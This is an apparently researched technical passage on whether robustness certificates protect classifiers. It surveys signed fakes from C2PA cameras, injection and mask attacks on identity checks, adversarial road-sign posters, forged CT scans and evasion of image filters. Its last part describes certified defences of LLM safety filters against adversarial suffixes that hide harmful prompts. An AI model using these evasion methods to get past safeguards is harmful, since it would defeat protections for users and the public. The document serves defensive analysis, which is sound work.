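Leaving out its other statements, the manifest for a file m contains the hash h = H(m) and the signature Sign(k, h), where H is the hash function and k is the private key. An attacker who changes a pixel produces a file m′ with H(m′) ≠ h, so the check fails. If the attacker also replaces h, the manifest needs a new signature, which only someone with k can produce. With a 256-bit hash, the chance that a given altered file has the same hash is about one in 10⁷⁷.

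A robustness certificate tolerates changes of up to ε, whereas a working signature exposes any change. The signature would therefore stop an attacker who adds faint noise to a genuine photograph's file.

This strictness causes a practical problem because classifiers rarely take the original file. Shrinking a photograph to 32 by 32 pixels changes its hash, so the system has to check the full file first and then shrink it in software that the attacker cannot access. C2PA lets editing programs record earlier versions of a picture, each with its own manifest, but the recipient must then trust every program in the chain. Someone can also remove a manifest, as C2PA's security notes discuss. A system that relies on signatures therefore has to reject unsigned pictures, including many genuine ones.

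According to C2PA's guide, a valid signature establishes that the record is intact, that it belongs to this file, and that its signer is on the trust list. The standard does not address whether the statements in the record are true. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, bases trust on the signer's identity. Anyone who accepts a signed photograph therefore relies on the camera's maker to ensure that its cameras sign only what their sensors capture.

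### Genuine devices that signed false pictures

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a flaw eight days later. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, the photographer Adam Horshack first got a valid signature for a picture from a camera that had no signing certificate. In the following weeks, he got a Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. The signed file contained an exact digital copy of the generated picture, so this was an injection attack rather than a photograph of a screen. A flaw in one of the camera's functions had let outside image data reach the signing step without anyone stealing the key.

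Nikon suspended the service and revoked every signing certificate it had issued, which also invalidated the credentials on honest photographers' earlier pictures. Fakes still passed, because a camera could continue signing if its owner did not connect it to Nikon's online service, and the available verification tools did not check for revocation by default. When Horshack turned that check on, the fake pictures failed it.

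Revoking a camera's credentials is slow, even when everyone checks for revocations. A newspaper can withdraw a picture after the camera's maker announces a flaw, but by then a classifier may already have opened an account or unlocked a door in response to a false input.

The other failure involved phones. In September 2025, Lynch and Hanna announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google's Pixel Camera app had reached Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating that C2PA then defined. On 25 August 2026, Buchanan published in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* an AI-generated picture that passed verification as an unedited photograph from that app. Buchanan also posted a forged video that YouTube labelled as captured with a camera. The label soon disappeared, and Buchanan posted another forgery.

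The phone's private key stayed inside a protected chip throughout, but as Buchanan puts it, "an attacker does not need the raw key material". Software with full control of the phone can pass any data to the chip and request a signature. Nothing in that data shows whether it is a photograph or the output of an image generator.

A valid signature proves only that someone with access to the key requested a signature on this file. To conclude that the file came from a sensor, the recipient must also know that every device with a trusted key will sign only its own sensor's output. An attacker needs just one device that will sign other files, and can use it to sign any number of them until the authority revokes the device's certificate and the recipient checks for the revocation.

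Phones use attestation to defend against tampering. Before Google issues a signing certificate, the phone has to report that its startup software is locked, that it runs the manufacturer's system, and which security update it has. Buchanan points out that exploiting a flaw in the running system changes none of these facts, so a compromised phone still passes.

Updates can close known software flaws, but governments and forensics companies keep stocks of undisclosed ones. Buchanan first forged signatures with a cheap attack on the phone's hardware, which an update usually cannot fix, and concludes that C2PA on Android is broken beyond realistic repair. That may be slightly too strong, since one Samsung phone was no longer vulnerable to Buchanan's method after an update. But a security claim would require showing that attackers cannot compromise any of the trusted phone models, and the demonstration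 used the highest-rated platform.

### Signing at the sensor

Apple (2026) criticises the practice of signing a picture at the end of the phone's processing. By then, an attacker may have fed false pixel data into the connection from the sensor or altered the picture through the operating system. In September 2026, Apple introduced Reference Image, an optional mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, which signs earlier:

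1. The sensor restarts in a special mode that prevents its own firmware from modifying pixel data.
2. It signs the raw pixel values immediately after capture.
3. A separate security chip signs the few details that come from outside the sensor, such as the focal length. These details cannot change the pixel values.
4. The phone attaches two signed times from Apple's servers, one from before the capture and one from after it.
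5. If the owner wants a viewable picture, the phone sends this "digital negative" to Apple's servers. They check the signatures, apply the minimum necessary processing and sign the result.

Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, adds that each sensor generates its own key pair in the factory and never releases the private key. An attacker who takes over the phone's operating system should not be able to sign a file of their choice with that key, because the sensor signs only what it has just captured. Apple published the design only in September 2026, so outside researchers have had little time to test it.

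Apple's servers also use a private AI model to score whether the raw data has the physical characteristics expected of Apple's sensors. If the pictures from one sensor drift too far from the expected pattern, Apple can revoke them all. These scores are probabilities, so they serve as a backup to the signature.

Gregory works for the human rights organisation WITNESS, helped write guiding principles for C2PA, and received a briefing from Apple before the launch. Gregory calls the capture method the most reliable yet for showing that a photograph depicts reality, but notes that Apple does not state in its technical description whether its fraud analysis looks for photographed screens. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that software developers also raised the problem of photographed screens, objected that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's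 cloud, and questioned whether identity verification was a suitable use.

The phone's time stamps can be too far apart to prove that an applicant took a photograph during an identity check. The phone collects a new one about every 15 minutes on average, and the latest one sets the earliest time the next photograph could have been taken. If a bank opens a check at 12:10 and the phone's last time stamp is from 12:00, the signed times cannot show whether the applicant took the photograph during the check or a few minutes before it.

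In August, before Apple's announcement, Buchanan predicted that Apple's control over its own hardware might lead attackers to photograph screens. A signing sensor that works correctly will also sign a photograph of a screen.

### Injected video in remote identity checks

Many services verify identity remotely. The applicant photographs an identity document and films their own face, and a program compares the two. Here the attacker is the applicant and may own the device that runs the check. A program called a virtual camera can give an app a prepared video in place of the live feed, so the attacker doesn't need to put a mask or a screen in front of the camera.

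The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers these attacks in the 2025 revision of its identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4. In the volume on enrolling new users, Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, define injection attacks as those that insert modified or forged media between the point of capture and the component that makes the comparison. They distinguish requirements ("SHALL") from recommendations ("SHOULD"):

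| Measure for remote identity checks | Status |
|---|---|
| Technical controls that raise confidence in the sensor, such as detecting a virtual camera, a device emulator or a jailbroken device | Required |
| Analysis of all submitted media for signs of modification or forgery | Required |
| Authenticated protected channels for all exchanges of data | Required |
| Authentication of the capture sensor, or device attestation | Recommended |
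| A search for traces of known generative AI and deepfake tools | Recommended |
| Random requests, such as moving an object between the camera and the face | Required when a person conducts the check by video |

The guidelines require controls that "increase confidence that digital media is being produced by a genuine sensor", which is well short of proof. They set no numerical limit on how many injected videos may get through. Providers must test their image analysis against known forgeries and document how many it misses, but any miss rate is acceptable if they disclose it on request.

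A protected channel stops outsiders from altering data on its way to the server, but it doesn't protect against the person who controls the phone. Authenticating the sensor would address this more directly, yet the guidelines only recommend it, probably because applicants use all kinds of phones and computers. Providers may use attestation instead, but it has the weakness that Buchanan demonstrated.

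NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* gives the example of a deepfake video that imitates the person on a stolen driving licence. It suggests defences including sensor authentication, monitoring of incoming files, and checks for a live person. According to Temoshok and colleagues, the live-person checks make injection harder, because the forged video has to pass them too, but cannot address every case.

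### Masks, prints and screens

If the attacker cannot inject data, they can still put something in front of a genuine camera. Detectors of presentation attacks look for signs that the subject is really there, such as depth, the texture of skin or a response to a prompt. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines several error rates for them:

- The **attack presentation classification error rate** is the share of fakes of one kind that the detector classifies as genuine.
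- The **bona fide presentation classification error rate** is the share of genuine presentations that it classifies as fake.
- The **impostor attack presentation accept rate** is the share of fakes of one kind that get past the whole system, including the comparison with the reference photograph.

For remote checks, Temoshok and colleagues require the impostor attack presentation accept rate, the share of fake-face attacks that succeed, to be below 7%. They also require the face comparison to wrongly match impostors who show their own faces at most once in 10,000 attempts. A system can therefore meet both requirements even if a fake face succeeds nearly 700 times as often as an impostor's own face.

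If just under 7% of attempts succeed, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. The attempts are unlikely to be independent, since an attacker who finds a mask that works can use it again. The tested rate also depends on the fakes the laboratory chose to make. Like certified accuracy on clean photographs, it is measured on one collection of inputs, and an attacker may use an input outside that collection.

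The rules for identity documents are looser. Automated checks may accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents, but providers must also check that the document is physically present and not a manipulated digital copy.

Camera makers have also begun to check for photographs of screens. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can check that the camera recorded a real, three-dimensional subject and not a flat image on a screen. According to Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication*, the camera stores depth data with the C2PA signature when the photographer presses the shutter. As of December 2026, the check covers still photographs but not video. Sony warns that the check verifies how a photograph was made and cannot confirm that the photograph shows what someone claims it shows.

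Depth information exposes only some kinds of staged scene:

| What a genuine camera records | Is the signature valid? | Would a depth check expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| A screen that fills the frame with a generated picture | Yes | Yes, if the check works |
| A person in a realistic mask | Yes | Probably not, because a mask has the depth of a face |
| A street with a misleading poster beside the road | Yes | Probably not, because real road signs are flat as well |
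| An ordinary scene that the classifier happens to get wrong | Yes | No |

### Objects made to be misread

Driver-assistance systems in many cars read road signs through a camera behind the windscreen. Researchers have designed stickers and posters to fool these systems. A hiding attack changes a real sign so that the system misses it, and an appearing attack makes the system report a sign that isn't there. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) was the first to demonstrate a physical attack of this kind on a commercial classification system. Its printed signs consistently fooled a car in real driving conditions.

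Later tests on more cars had mixed results. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published hiding attacks on four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. They designed the stickers on two publicly available networks, hoping the effect would carry over to the cars. They tested 30 combinations of attack, car model and sign, using only signs that each car could read, and drove past each altered sign three times.

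The attacks failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to unfamiliar networks. Both successes involved the same car's recognition of stop signs. Three failures are weak evidence about any single combination, since an attack that works 63% of the time would fail all three trials in about one case in 20. Together, though, the results show that success on research networks was a poor predictor of success on these cars.

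Wang and colleagues found a likely reason in how the cars store detected signs. When they showed a sign for one to three seconds and then hid it for up to a minute, three of the four cars kept it in memory and cleared it only after driving past its location. A hiding attack therefore has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once.

Suppose a car has n separate chances to detect a sign, and an attack works at each of them with probability p, independently of the others. The chances of success are then

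hiding: pⁿ  appearing: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.6 and n = 6, a hiding attack succeeds about 5% of the time and an appearing attack succeeds 99.6% of the time. When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, some hiding attacks that had seemed 50% to 90% effective dropped to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the network.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, concentrated on appearing attacks. They used a diffusion model to design posters that a car should read as a sign but a person should not. For a stop sign, they kept some of the sign's features in the text prompt but replaced the word "STOP" with, for example, a painted ghost. They then adjusted the diffusion model's starting noise and text settings to reduce

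L = L_s + λL_d.

The term L_s falls as the picture matches the altered description more closely, and L_d falls as the detector's score for the chosen sign rises towards its detection threshold. The weight λ balances the two terms. During the search, the program placed each design on street backgrounds and varied its appearance so that the effect would hold under different viewing conditions.

The team printed the designs as posters 60 centimetres square and drove two commercial cars from leading brands past them, ten times per arrangement. One poster imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign and another a "Children Crossing" sign. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of all runs. The team cleared the cars' memory between runs, so earlier detections did not inflate the figure.

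This does not contradict the 6.67% that Wang and colleagues measured, because the two teams tested different attacks on different cars, and a car's memory for signs helps an attack that makes it detect a sign that isn't there. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that two cars and two kinds of sign are too few to show how widely the attack would work.

They also filmed posters outdoors with a camera configured like those of a self-driving system. Research detectors reported the false sign in 83.3% of video frames overall. The rate for the false stop sign was 85.4% in sunshine and 47.8% at night, while the rate for the false speed limit sign stayed above 96% in all conditions. In a driving simulator, the car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten trials. It never stopped for the earlier attacks they tested there, because it detected them only at short range.

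For such a poster to count as an adversarial input, people must not see the sign that the car reports. In a study with 121 participants, 21% thought the team's designs contained the real sign, versus 90% for genuine signs. A version of an earlier attack that kept the word "STOP" misled 68% of participants, so a detector that reports a stop sign there is arguably right. The team's posters still stood out, since only 41% of participants thought they were likely to appear in daily life.

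In another experiment, Ma and colleagues removed the text from the description of a stop sign. Only 19% of human answers still identified the result as a stop sign, while the detector did so 82% of the time. Removing the shape lowered the detector's rate to 62%. This suggests that people and detectors disagree because people rely mainly on the word, while the detector relies more on shape and colour.

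Existing defences offered little help. One filter that removes suspicious regions reduced the attack's success to 44%, but the system then detected only 4% of genuine signs. Another kept 97% of genuine detections but let 83% of the attacks through. A third defence, which checks whether the detector's answer fits the meaning of the picture, caught only the designs without text. The team suggests training detectors to pay more attention to text, so that an attacker would have to include writing that people could also read.

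The cameras worked correctly in all of these tests. If they had signed their pictures at the sensor, every signature would have been valid.

### Why a signed photograph can be far from a clean one

Let c(s) be the photograph that a camera takes of a scene s. A perfect signature on a photograph z proves that z = c(s) for some physical scene s. The provenance premise requires a clean photograph x, chosen without the attacker's influence, such that ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε. If the attacker arranged the scene, there may be no such x.

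If an attacker's poster covers 5% of a street photograph shrunk to CIFAR-10 size, it affects about 154 of the 3,072 values. The natural candidate for x is a photograph of the same street without the poster. If the poster changes each affected value by 0.3, the L2 distance between the two photographs is √154 × 0.3, or about 3.7, which is more than seven times a certified radius of 0.5. The L∞ distance is 0.3, also far beyond the usual limit of 8/255.

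A signature does make the attacker's work harder. Instead of writing pixel values directly, the attacker has to stage a scene, and the design must survive printing, lighting and the camera's optics. Ma and colleagues showed with posters that this is possible, at least for road signs. If nothing checks for screens, an attacker can also show a genuine camera almost any generated picture on a screen and get a valid signature on a close copy.

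Signatures also don't stop the test set attack, because an attacker can take ordinary photographs with a genuine camera and submit any that the classifier gets wrong.

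## Where the premise can be defended

Whether the provenance premise holds depends on where the classifier is deployed. The same network, with the same certificates, may be well protected inside a locked housing but exposed on a website where anyone can upload a file. Engineers set out such dependencies in an assurance argument, which states a claim about a system along with the evidence and assumptions that support it. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* quotes a standard that requires the argument to show that a system "will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment".

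### The parts of an assurance argument

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) lists its six main parts:

- A goal is a claim that the argument has to support.
- A strategy explains how smaller goals add up to a larger one.
- A solution is a piece of evidence, such as a test result or a proof.
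- A context describes the system and surroundings that the claim covers.
- An assumption is a statement that the argument accepts as true without evidence.
- A justification gives the reasoning behind a choice.

Reviewers then look for defeaters, which *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes as reasons the evidence may not support a claim. *Defeater Cards* (2026) gives the example of evidence whose scope does not match the claim. This mismatch occurs if a developer cites a certificate for inputs that may lie outside its radius.

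Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) provide reusable patterns for such arguments in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The top goal of these patterns is that a machine-learning component meets its safety requirements in a defined environment. Hawkins and colleagues explicitly assume that those requirements are correct, and they expect the safety case for the whole system to support this assumption with a separate argument.

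Further down the tree, developers can use tests, formal proofs or both to show that a requirement is met. If they use a proof, they must also show that its assumptions about the system and its surroundings are valid. The provenance premise belongs under this goal. The guidance does not develop the goal further, so developers have to write that part themselves.

Hawkins and colleagues doubt that certificates for single images are useful evidence. They point out that proving a network withstands pixel changes below 0.06 around one picture does little to show how it will perform in rain. They focus on accidents and mention hostile inputs only briefly, but an argument with the same structure works for a security claim.

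### A worked argument

Suppose a classifier has a certified accuracy of 95% at an L∞ radius of 8/255, measured on 10,000 test images. (This is generous, since Gowal and colleagues certified only about 32% of CIFAR-10 at that radius.) Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is at least about 93.8%. A short argument for the classifier's security might read:

1. **Top goal:** an attacker can cause a wrong label on at most 6.2% of inputs.
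2. **Context:** this classifier, installed at this site, against an attacker who knows its weights.
3. **Strategy:** apply the theorem of Mangal and colleagues and support each of its conditions.
4. **Supporting goal:** certified accuracy on the site's clean inputs is at least 93.8%.
5. **Solution:** the certification results for the test images.
6. **First assumption:** no change of up to 8/255 per pixel value alters what a clean input shows.
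7. **Second assumption:** every input that reaches the classifier is a clean input changed by no more than 8/255 per value.

The supporting goal fails if the test images came from somewhere other than the site, or if the certificate and the second assumption measure distance differently. Cullen and colleagues warn that such a mismatch can create a false sense of security. For an image with 3,072 values, an L2 certificate of radius 0.5 covers every L∞ change only up to 0.5/√3,072, or about 0.009. That is a little over 2 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, so it would not support an argument about changes of up to 8 steps.

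The second assumption is the provenance premise, and an honest argument would turn it into a goal with evidence of its own. Four sub-claims could support it:

| Sub-claim | Possible evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ordinary process chooses the inputs | Access rules and records of who sent what | Someone with a reason to cheat can submit an input or choose which one to submit |
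| The data match what the sensor recorded, apart from changes within the radius | Sealed wiring or signed capture | An exposed connection, or a trusted device that signs outside data |
| No attacker arranges what the sensor records | A locked or supervised space | A mask, poster or disguised object in front of the sensor |
| Operators notice a breach and stop relying on the classifier in time | Inspections, alarms and drills | A test breach that nobody notices |

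Hawkins and colleagues require monitoring of key assumptions throughout a system's use. In their example, a pedestrian detector is meant only for daylight, so the car measures the light and hands control to the driver when it gets too dark. A system cannot measure provenance this way, because it has no clean original to compare with the input. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest checking that inputs are statistically close to the training data, but a realistic generated picture can pass that check. Operators would do better to monitor seals, access records and signatures.

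The certificate helps against attackers when the controls stop large changes but let small ones through. If the first three sub-claims held perfectly and the channel allowed no changes, it would add nothing. Few attackers are limited to only small changes, but accidents often cause small changes, so a certificate may be more useful as evidence of reliability than of security.

### Six deployments compared

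| Deployment | Who chooses the input? | Could an attacker write the data? | Could an attacker stage the scene? | Can the premise be defended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed inspection camera | The production line | Only after breaking in | Only someone who handles the parts | Yes, for the factory's own parts |
| Scans inside one hospital network | Hospital staff | Yes, if the network is poorly protected | With difficulty | Yes, with signed scans and a protected network |
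| Road-sign recognition | Whatever is beside the road | Only by tampering with the car | Yes | No |
| Remote identity check | The applicant | Often | Yes | No |
| Moderation of uploaded images | The user | Yes | Yes | No |
| Malware detection | The sender of the file | Yes | No sensor is involved | No |

### Inspection cameras and hospital scans

The premise is easiest to defend for a sealed inspection camera. Suppose the camera photographs each part on a conveyor under fixed lighting, and a computer in the same locked housing decides whether the part has a fault. The order of production determines the inputs, and nobody can send the computer a file. The factory can also collect test images from the same camera, which strengthens the evidence for certified accuracy.

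If pixel values are proportional to brightness, a lamp that dims by 3% as it ages changes no value by more than 0.03. An L∞ certificate of radius 8/255 (about 0.031) therefore covers this dimming on the images it applies to. An L2 certificate of radius 0.5 might not, because the same dimming can move a bright image of 3,072 values by an L2 distance of up to about 1.7.

The argument is weaker if the camera inspects parts from an outside supplier. A supplier who is paid only for parts that pass has a reason to hide a crack under paint, which can change the image by far more than the radius. A technician with a key to the housing could also replace images. Replacing one in every 1,000 would raise the limit on the average error rate only from 6.2% to about 6.3%, but the certificate would not cover the replaced images. The premise is defensible for parts made in the factory, provided that nobody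 who handles them or the computer gains from a wrong answer.

Hospital staff choose whom to scan, and a patient can't easily change what the inside of their body looks like. The weak point is the path from the scanner to the classifier, which Mirsky and colleagues tested in *CT-GAN* (2019). With a hospital's permission, they connected a small device to its network and intercepted CT scans. Separately, they used a generative model to add or remove signs of lung cancer, and the altered scans misled radiologists in most cases.

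If a radiologist sees cancer in a forged scan, a classifier that outputs "cancer" has labeled the image correctly, even though the image misrepresents the patient. A perfect classifier would still lead to a misdiagnosis, so the hospital needs to protect the scan itself, for example by having the scanner sign it digitally and sending it over an authenticated connection.

Hawkins and colleagues say that developers of a cancer-screening system must specify which types and settings of X-ray machine it accepts, because performance can vary between them. For the same reason, the argument doesn't cover a scan that a patient brings from another hospital until someone tests the classifier on scans from that source. The hospital that sends the scans could also be the attacker if an insurer uses the classifier to approve payments, because the hospital may profit from a wrong answer. *Adversarial attacks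 on medical machine learning* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2019) raised this danger. The premise is defensible for signed scans that guide treatment within one hospital, but not for scans submitted with a bill.

### Road signs and remote identity checks

Although a car can protect the connection between its camera and its computer, it can't control the road scene the camera records. The posters that Ma and colleagues tested defeat the sub-claim about the scene, and protecting the data better would not restore it.

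Using several video frames doesn't solve this either. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that must be 80% accurate but cannot achieve this on every frame, so the system takes a majority vote over several. If each frame had an 80% chance of being right and the errors were independent, a vote over five frames would be right about 94% of the time. But a misleading poster appears in every frame, so the errors are not independent and all five votes may be wrong. A map of known signs gives better protection because putting up a poster does not change the map. The provenance premise cannot be defended on a public road, and a safety argument should rely on independent checks like the map.

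More of the sub-claims fail for remote identity checks, because the applicant chooses the input, controls the scene and often owns the device. NIST's guide to attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2 (2025), gives real examples. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks it ran for US state agencies. People wore masks, used deepfakes or presented pictures and videos of others. In a later case, prosecutors said a man used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

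An attacker using any of these methods doesn't have to keep the change small enough for a certificate to cover. Moving the check to a staffed office would make the argument much stronger, even with the same classifier and certificates, because the office would own the camera and an employee could spot a mask or a screen.

### Uploaded images and malware

When a website moderates images, its users supply the inputs, so the premise is false. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) examined how real advertisers get sexually explicit pictures past automatic filters. They collected about 4 million images from two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, and built a tool to find evasive advertisements. The tool looks for text or a QR code, then checks the part of the picture that shows a person, because advertisers have to leave enough visible to attract customers.

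The tool found 4,353 evasive images. The advertisers had distorted them in ways that people could easily see:

| Type of change | Share of the images |
|---|---|
| Visible noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blurring | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency or overlay | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many images combined several changes. Four widely used detectors each caught between 28.5% and 39.7% of the images, and 35.6% got past all four. These rates understate the detectors' normal performance because the study counted an image only if at least one detector had missed it.

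Yuan and colleagues also searched the collection for images with almost invisible changes that fooled all four detectors, and found none. To check that their tool could find such images, they made 200 with a standard attack on one of the detectors. That detector missed all 200, while the tool found 196. Advertisers therefore probably did not use such changes, at least on these two platforms in 2018.

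NIST describes a study that offers further support. It examined a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

A certificate would have given little protection against these changes. If a coloured block covers a tenth of a CIFAR-10-sized image and changes each value there by 0.5, the L2 distance from the original image is about 8.8, more than 17 times a certified radius of 0.5. Goldwasser and colleagues cite Yuan's findings as a reason to study arbitrary test inputs, and their abstention guarantees suit a platform that can review images in daily batches. A security argument for moderation should not rely on the provenance premise.

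In malware detection, the attacker has even more control because they write every byte of the file. No sensor produces the file, so defenders can't protect it by signing sensor output. A software publisher's signature can show who released a program, but a detector also has to classify files from unknown publishers.

The attacker's one restriction is that the file must still do its harmful work. NIST notes that attacks designed for images often produce unusable results in security applications, where an arbitrary change can break a program. But this restriction does not limit how far the file may differ from earlier files.

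Certificates nevertheless exist for files. *RS-Del* (Huang et al., 2023) certifies a detector against a limited number of inserted, deleted or replaced bytes. It reports a certified accuracy of 91% for up to 128 such edits, which is about 0.013% of a one-million-byte program. The certificate can stop someone from disguising a known malicious file with a few edits, but the premise is false for malware too, because someone who writes a new program has no known file to stay close to.

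### Prompts to language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A safety filter can check each prompt, the text a user submits, and block harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues proposed a certificate for such filters in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023). Their method, erase-and-check, protects against text that someone adds to a harmful prompt to hide it from the filter. The simplest version covers additions at the end:

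1. Choose the greatest number of added tokens to guard against, d.
2. Check the whole prompt with the filter.
3. Erase the last token and check again, then erase the last two, and so on up to d.
4. Block the prompt if the filter flags any version.

Suppose the filter recognises a harmful prompt P, and someone adds up to d tokens to the end. One of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests is then exactly P, so the filter flags it. Whatever the added tokens are, erase-and-check therefore detects at least as many of the lengthened prompts as the filter detects of the originals. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter and d = 20, Kumar and colleagues reported that erase-and-check provably detected 93% of harmful test prompts and passed 94% of safe ones.

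The number of checks grows quickly if tokens can be added anywhere in the prompt instead of only at the end. For a 50-token prompt, covering up to 20 tokens at the end takes 21 checks. Covering one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere takes 811. If the added tokens may be scattered, covering just three takes 20,876.

In a later version, Kumar and colleagues replaced Llama 2 with a small classifier trained for the task, which was faster and more accurate. *SmoothLLM* (Robey and colleagues, 2023) instead makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that an adversarial suffix stops working once enough of its characters change.

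These guarantees cover only additions to a given prompt, but a user can write anything. If someone phrases a request in a way the filter doesn't recognise, there may be no P for the erasures to recover. Like certified accuracy for images, the 93% therefore applies only to a test set and a bounded set of edits to it.

In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) build arguments without such a limit. They count any input that may lead to unintended output as an attack, even if the user meant no harm, and they expect some attacks to succeed. Their arguments combine access controls, input filters, training, output checks and safeguards for whoever uses the output. They treat new attacks as defeaters that should prompt developers to revise the argument.

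In their example of a system that translates computer code, developers can check the output instead of relying on a claim about the input. They can run tests on the translated program, and a failed test reveals an error however the user worded the request. Ordinary conversation offers fewer such tests, so an argument about a chatbot has to rely more on filters and monitoring.

### Evasion in NIST's guide and the EU AI Act

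A developer may want to cite a certificate to show that a system meets an official definition of robustness. Whether the certificate shows this depends partly on what the definition counts as evasion, the usual term for fooling a model after it has been trained.

Three passages in NIST's AI 100-2 describe a change to an existing sample, but only one requires the result to stay close to the original. That passage says evasion attacks modify test samples into adversarial examples that are "similar to the original sample". The main section on evasion says attackers "often" need only a minimal change. The glossary defines an adversarial example as "a modified testing sample" that causes a mistake and sets no limit on the modification.

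An image generated from scratch fits these definitions poorly, because it has no original. Some of NIST's own examples have no original either. NIST lists wearing a mask in front of a camera as real-world evasion, though the wearer hasn't modified a test sample. The guide also names randomized smoothing and formal verification among the three most resilient kinds of defence. A reader who combined that judgement with the narrowest definition could easily overestimate what a certificate covers.

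Article 15 of the EU AI Act is broader. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, calls for measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" and does not mention an original input or a maximum change. A generated picture, a misleading poster and a newly written file all seem to qualify. An unmodified photograph that an attacker picks because the model gets it wrong is a less clear case, since the attacker did not design it.

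Even so, people may read the narrower meaning into the law. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, explains hostile test data in terms of "perturbed examples". The term is standard in the research field, but it covers only some of the inputs the Act's wording describes.

A certificate can therefore support only part of a claim under Article 15. A developer could accurately write that for 95% of clean test images, the model's label is correct and no change of up to 8/255 per pixel value can alter it. To claim resilience against inputs designed to cause mistakes, the developer would also need an argument for the provenance premise or evidence about other defences. Article 15 calls for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks "where appropriate", so a regulator could reasonably ask for more than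 a proof about small changes.

These duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The list in Annex III excludes biometric checks whose sole purpose is to confirm a claimed identity, so many remote identity checks may be exempt. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties for systems on that list now start on 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says the Act will take full effect in 2028.

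### Why use a certificate where the premise fails?

A certificate still rules out one class of attack. Advertisers in Yuan's study did not need invisible changes, because obvious ones worked. If platforms learn to catch the obvious ones, advertisers may turn to small changes, and a certified filter would limit how often those succeed. Attackers are also limited in how much they can change, since an advertisement must remain attractive and a malicious program must still run.

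But certification can make other attacks easier. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks label about 95% of clean images correctly, while the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 manages 75%. A moderation filter that lost this much accuracy would misclassify 25% of clean images instead of 5%, and users could exploit those errors without altering anything. The 2026 method with 85.4% clean accuracy would still nearly triple the error rate. That would be a bad tradeoff for a platform whose attackers behave like those in Yuan's study. A smoothed classifier could make sense as a second check alongside an ordinary filter, if the platform blocks an image when either one flags it and can tolerate the extra false alarms.

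Certificates also allow fairer comparisons between defences. NIST reports that researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and later another 13 defences. A defence that looks strong against current attacks may fail against later ones, but a correctly computed certificate remains valid. If two classifiers have certified accuracies of 40% and 30% on the same images, with the same radius and distance, no new attack can reverse that ranking. The ranking applies only to small changes, and a different classifier may do better against rotation or blurring.

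Cullen and colleagues recommend broader comparisons that include running time, memory and the size of model each method can handle. They see the annual verification contest as a good start, although it leaves out randomized smoothing and methods based on Lipschitz constants. They also advise operators to show certificates only to trusted users, because an attacker who knows a certified radius knows how far to move an input before a mistake becomes possible.
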